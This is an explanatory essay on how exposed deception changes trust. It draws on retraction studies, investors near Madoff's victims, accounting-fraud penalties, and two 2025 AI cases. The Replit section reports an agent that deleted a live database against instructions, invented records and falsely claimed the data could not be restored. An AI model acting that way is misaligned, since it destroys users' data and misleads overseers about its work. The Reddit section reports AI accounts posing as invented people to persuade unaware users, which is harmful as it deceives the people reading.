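Real scandals can last for years, and people lose savings, careers or companies in them. But nobody assigns deceptions at random, so the people near a fraud may differ from people elsewhere in ways that also affect how they behave. Researchers need a comparison group that the deception did not reach to separate lost trust from everything else that changed at the time, and they need cases of both lies and mistakes to compare the two.

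### Retracted scientific papers

Among records of real deceptions, scientific retractions come closest to providing both a comparison with honest error and a measure of trust. A journal may retract a paper because the author invented the data or because somebody honestly mislabelled a sample. The evidence in the author's earlier papers has not changed, so if other scientists start citing those papers less, they probably trust the author less.

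Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared American biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted with researchers who had not. After the retraction, citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted articles fell by an average of 10 per cent relative to the comparison group. Azoulay and his colleagues explain the fall as Bayesian updating by readers, who took the retraction as evidence that the earlier work was weaker than they had thought.

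That average combines fraud with honest error. When the researchers separated the two, they found that eminent scientists lost more citations than less distinguished ones after misconduct, but not after an honest mistake. A strong reputation seems to have increased the damage from fraud, perhaps because readers had relied on it more, or because fraud by a famous scientist attracts more publicity.

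This is evidence that the scientific community treats dishonesty differently from error. It does not show how much more the average scientist loses from fraud than from error, because the contrast concerns which scientists lose most. Misconduct also includes more than lying about results. Plagiarists deceive readers about who did the work, but their data may be sound.

Citations measure reliance imperfectly. A scientist who loses his laboratory gives fewer talks and publishes fewer papers that cite his own work, so his citations could fall even if nobody distrusted him. A colleague might also believe an old result but not cite it, to avoid an awkward question from a reviewer.

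Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, compared earlier papers by authors with a retraction to closely matched papers by others. Citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves. Honest scientists are presumably more likely to report their own errors, and reporting an error is itself a sign of honesty, so it's hard to say whether their existing honesty or the act of reporting protected them. The chatbot that corrected its own health claim may have benefited in the same way.

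### Investors who lived near Madoff's victims

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with money from new ones. It collapsed in December 2008, and a court later ordered $17 billion in restitution. Many victims must have withdrawn money from other investments because they needed it, so their withdrawals are a poor measure of trust.

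Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, studied investment advisers who had nothing to do with Madoff. They took the victims' addresses from court documents and counted an adviser as exposed if the postal areas around its offices had an average of at least one victim. They left out every firm alleged to have invested with him. One of the excluded firms, Ivy Asset Management, lost about $236 million in the fraud, less than 2 per cent of the $14.3 billion it managed in 2007. By its last filing, in 2011, it managed $206 million.

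The remaining sample contained 3,951 advisers. The researchers measured how the assets of exposed advisers changed between 2006–07 and 2009–10, then subtracted the change among less exposed advisers. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, including most of the financial crisis. They did the same for deposits at bank branches, expecting people who no longer trusted advisers to move their money somewhere safer.

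| Change in exposed areas, relative to less exposed ones | Few adjustments | Adjusted for local and business differences | Adjusted, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets managed by investment advisers | −11.8% | −6.7% | −7.6% |
| Deposits at bank branches | +10.0% | +4.1% | +4.9% |

Madoff's victims were richer and older than average, so the analysis adjusts for factors such as wealth, age and the state of the local economy. These adjustments remove about half of the raw difference. The last column compares only exposed and unexposed advisers, or postal areas, that looked similar before the fraud, and the effect remains.

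Gurun and colleagues estimated that investors withdrew $363 billion from advisers because of Madoff's fraud, and that the victims' own losses could account for less than 5 per cent of this. If so, most of the money belonged to people he had taken nothing from. The total is less certain than the percentages, because the researchers applied the same estimated effect to every adviser's assets, and a few very large firms hold much of the money. If those firms' clients reacted less than the clients of small firms, the true figure is lower. It could also be higher, because the method subtracts whatever the two groups had in common and so misses any distrust that spread evenly across the country.

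#### Who withdrew, and from whom

Deposits rose by more than 5 per cent at banks in the same postal area as a Madoff victim and by almost 3 per cent at banks within ten miles of one. Beyond ten miles, they did not rise abnormally. Madoff had drawn many of his clients from Jewish communities, and withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in states that had both more victims and larger Jewish populations. Gurun and colleagues conclude that distrust spread mainly between people who knew each other, since local news would have spread it further than ten miles.

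The withdrawals also depended on the services an adviser offered. Advisers that ran private funds, a business similar to Madoff's, lost more. Advisers that also offered financial planning avoided about three-quarters of the loss. The firms that offered planning may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a personal relationship with clients protects an honest adviser from someone else's scandal.

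An adviser with custody of its clients' money, as Madoff's firm had, can steal it much more easily. Yet advisers with custody did not lose reliably more than those without it. Clients apparently judged advisers by familiarity and resemblance to Madoff, and paid little attention to whether an adviser could easily steal from them as he had.

In the two years after the fraud, 2.7 per cent of advisers went out of business and so had no chance to win clients back with good conduct. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the risk of closing by 1.2 percentage points.

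#### How long it lasted

The researchers also estimated the effect of exposure separately for each year from 2002 to 2012. Exposed advisers lost an unusual share of their assets only in 2009, and there was no sign that the money came back in the following years. This follow-up was much longer than in any of the laboratory studies, and the result looks like a low limit on how far trust can recover. But investors who moved their savings to a bank no longer saw how their old adviser behaved. Players in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game could watch a partner reform without risking anything, whereas these investors would have had to return to their adviser first. Some may also have stayed away out of habit.

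The financial crisis remains the main rival explanation. Wealthy older people might have reacted to it more cautiously than others, even without Madoff's fraud. This is less likely because the yearly estimates show no similar withdrawals in the same areas after the technology bubble burst, and because adjusting for local falls in house prices barely changed the result.

The researchers also usually saw only an adviser's total assets, which fall when investments do badly as well as when clients leave. But exposed advisers lost about 4 to 7 per cent more of their client accounts, and poor returns don't close accounts by themselves.

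It is less clear whether investors distrusted their advisers or the system meant to catch fraud. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had missed repeated warnings about Madoff. In Gallup surveys, confidence in the criminal justice system fell further among people more exposed to the fraud, but only among those with a college education or a higher income. A client might have thought her adviser was honest and still have left because she no longer believed that anyone would catch him if he were dishonest.

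The record can't show whether an honest failure would have done as much damage, because Madoff both lied to his clients and took their money, and no adviser in a comparable set of towns lost $17 billion through incompetence without deceiving clients.

### The price of false accounts

Companies that publish false accounts deceive their lenders, investors and trading partners. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation in which American authorities began enforcement between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38 per cent of their market value on average when the misconduct became public.

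Much of that loss would have occurred even if nobody had trusted the company any less. False accounts had inflated its share price, and shareholders could expect fines and lawsuits. Karpoff and colleagues estimated both amounts and subtracted them from the total loss. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning the future income a company loses because customers buy less and lenders and suppliers offer it worse terms.

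| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | Loss for each $1 by which the accounts had inflated the company's value | Loss for a company worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | 24.5% | $1.00 | about $9 million |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | $0.36 | about $3 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $2.71 | about $25 million |

The last column applies the average loss and the published shares to an invented company.

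On these figures, being found out costs a company far more than the false accounts added to its share price. The reputational loss was larger in companies that depended heavily on implicit contracts, which are legally unenforceable understandings, such as a customer's expectation that a manufacturer will still supply parts in ten years. This supports interpreting the loss as lost trust, because customers have to take such promises on faith.

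Still, the estimated loss of reputation is what remains after subtracting two other estimates, so it includes anything else that investors learned from the news. They may have realised that the managers were incompetent as well as dishonest, or expected legal proceedings to take up the managers' time for years. The figure also includes any errors in the two estimates. For example, if a company was worth less than its corrected accounts suggested, part of the apparent loss of reputation is a delayed correction of the share price.

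The measure is also a forecast, because a share price reflects what investors expect on the day of the news. A $25 million fall in market value means they expected customers and lenders to be warier for years. It doesn't show whether customers and lenders were warier, or for how long.

The sample also includes companies that did not set out to deceive. A 1977 law allowed the SEC to act against a company for inaccurate books or weak financial controls without proving intent, and every case in the sample included at least one such charge. Ninety-five per cent of cases also included other charges, such as fraud, insider trading and tax evasion. Many of the companies undoubtedly meant to deceive, but the 38 per cent figure is an average across the whole sample, and the published split does not separate deliberate fraud from careless bookkeeping.

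#### What later researchers questioned

News of false accounts rarely comes out all at once. A company may announce a problem, then an investigation, then charges and finally a settlement. A researcher has to decide which of these days to count and how much of each fall in the share price was due to the misconduct. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) warn that combining several events can distort the estimate of lost reputation. They used British cases because regulators there made a single public announcement that included the full penalty.

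The British estimate was similarly large, with reputational losses nearly nine times the fines. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Karpoff and colleagues compared American losses with all legal penalties, including lawsuit settlements, and found a ratio of more than 7.5. Still, the British evidence makes it unlikely that the American result came merely from counting too many days.

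Armour and colleagues also found that companies suffered a reputational loss when they harmed their own customers or investors, but not when they harmed third parties. In the market, at least, a company's partners seem to worry more about being harmed themselves than about a general lack of principle. The tax-return experiments, in which the victim was a distant tax office, may therefore understate how people react when someone lies to them.

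Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, collected the details of 1,099 SEC cases by hand to look for biases in four databases that researchers commonly use. Investors learn of misconduct through a complicated series of announcements, so a database that records only one of them may give the wrong date for its exposure.

### AI accounts in a debating forum

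No comparable records exist yet for deceptions involving AI systems. Several such deceptions became public in 2025, and two are well documented, but nobody measured trust before and after in both a group that was deceived and a group that was not.

In the first case, University of Zurich researchers tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The members did not know they were part of an experiment. Over roughly four months, AI accounts run by the researchers posted 1,783 comments there, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

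Readers assumed that they were arguing with people, and some of the accounts had invented identities that gave readers particular reasons to listen. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that these identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people who ran the accounts knew these identities were false, so they were deceiving readers through the AI accounts, whether or not a chatbot itself can lie.

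No user had exposed the AI accounts before the researchers told the forum's moderators about them. The moderators then alerted the forum's 3.8 million members in late April 2025, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The response was angry despite the researchers' disclosure. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

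*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) noted that trust came up repeatedly in the roughly 1,500 comments on the moderators' announcement. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

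Her question points to a spillover of distrust onto people, which the experiments on AI systems did not cover. When a member writes about surviving an assault, readers may now doubt that she exists. But comments on an announcement come from people who care enough to respond, so they can't show whether the other members changed how they read the forum.

The forum's record of deltas might show whether members became warier of strangers' stories after April 2025. Members who post an opinion award a delta to the author of a comment that changes their mind, and the Zurich researchers used these awards to measure their success. If members became warier, they should have awarded fewer deltas, especially for arguments that rested on personal experience. Awards may also rise or fall for other reasons, so a researcher would have to compare the change with that in similar forums.

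### The coding agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code on a user's instructions. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database and then invented reports and user data, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Lemkin considered the apparent cover-up worse than the deletion.

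The case involves several kinds of breach. The agent failed to follow instructions when it deleted the data, but the deletion involved no false statement. The agent also invented records, which Lemkin took as an attempt to hide the deletion, but accounts differ on whether it produced them before or after the data was deleted. If it produced them before, they can't have been an attempt to hide the deletion.

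The agent also told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state, but he then recovered the data himself. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. The second would be an honest error, as far as that phrase applies to software. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is correct, although headlines described a cover-up.

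Lemkin discovered the falsehood because he was able to test it. Many users of a coding agent could not have tested it and would have believed their data was gone. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers kept relying on a chatbot that had always been wrong.

After the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he would "never trust" Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The agent admitted violating his trust and instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said the company had backups. He also announced product changes, including automatic separation of live and development databases and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

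Within about a week of Masad's reply, SFist reported that Lemkin was still using Replit after what he called "mega improvements". The repair may have restored his trust within days of his "never", or he may have kept using a tool he distrusted because the new safeguards limited what it could do to him.

Masad's changes address the deletion but do little about the false reports. Separating the databases prevents an agent from destroying live data, whether it is incompetent or dishonest. It doesn't make the agent's later reports about its work more believable, although better rollback makes a false report less harmful. Lemkin is one customer, and he received the refund, the admission and the safeguards together, so the case can't show which of them mattered or what other customers did.

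### What growing use does and does not show

People use AI systems more every year despite scandals. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A company could present such a figure as proof that the public has forgiven its past scandals.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had grown.

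The survey doesn't show that exposed deceptions caused the fall in trust. The researchers had finished collecting answers before the Zurich experiment or the Replit deletion became public. People may trust AI less because of its errors or because they fear for their jobs. Increased use may also have lowered trust, if people who had never tried a chatbot expected it to be more accurate than it was. "AI" is also a broad term for a survey question, since someone may trust a program that reads X-rays but distrust a chatbot.

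Use of a product could keep growing after a deception even if everyone who heard about it reacted strongly. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 200 of them learn that it lied, and half of those 200 stop using it. In the same month, 300 people who don't know about the lie sign up. The chatbot now has 1,200 users. It would have had 1,300 without the lie, but nobody can observe that number.

The hundred who knew and stayed have not necessarily forgiven it either. Some may have employers that provide no other system, and others may find that every rival has the same fault. Some will keep relying on answers they don't trust, as many of Jones and colleagues' students did. Others will use the chatbot for recipes but take their medical questions elsewhere, and a count of weekly users doesn't separate them from people who believe everything it tells them.
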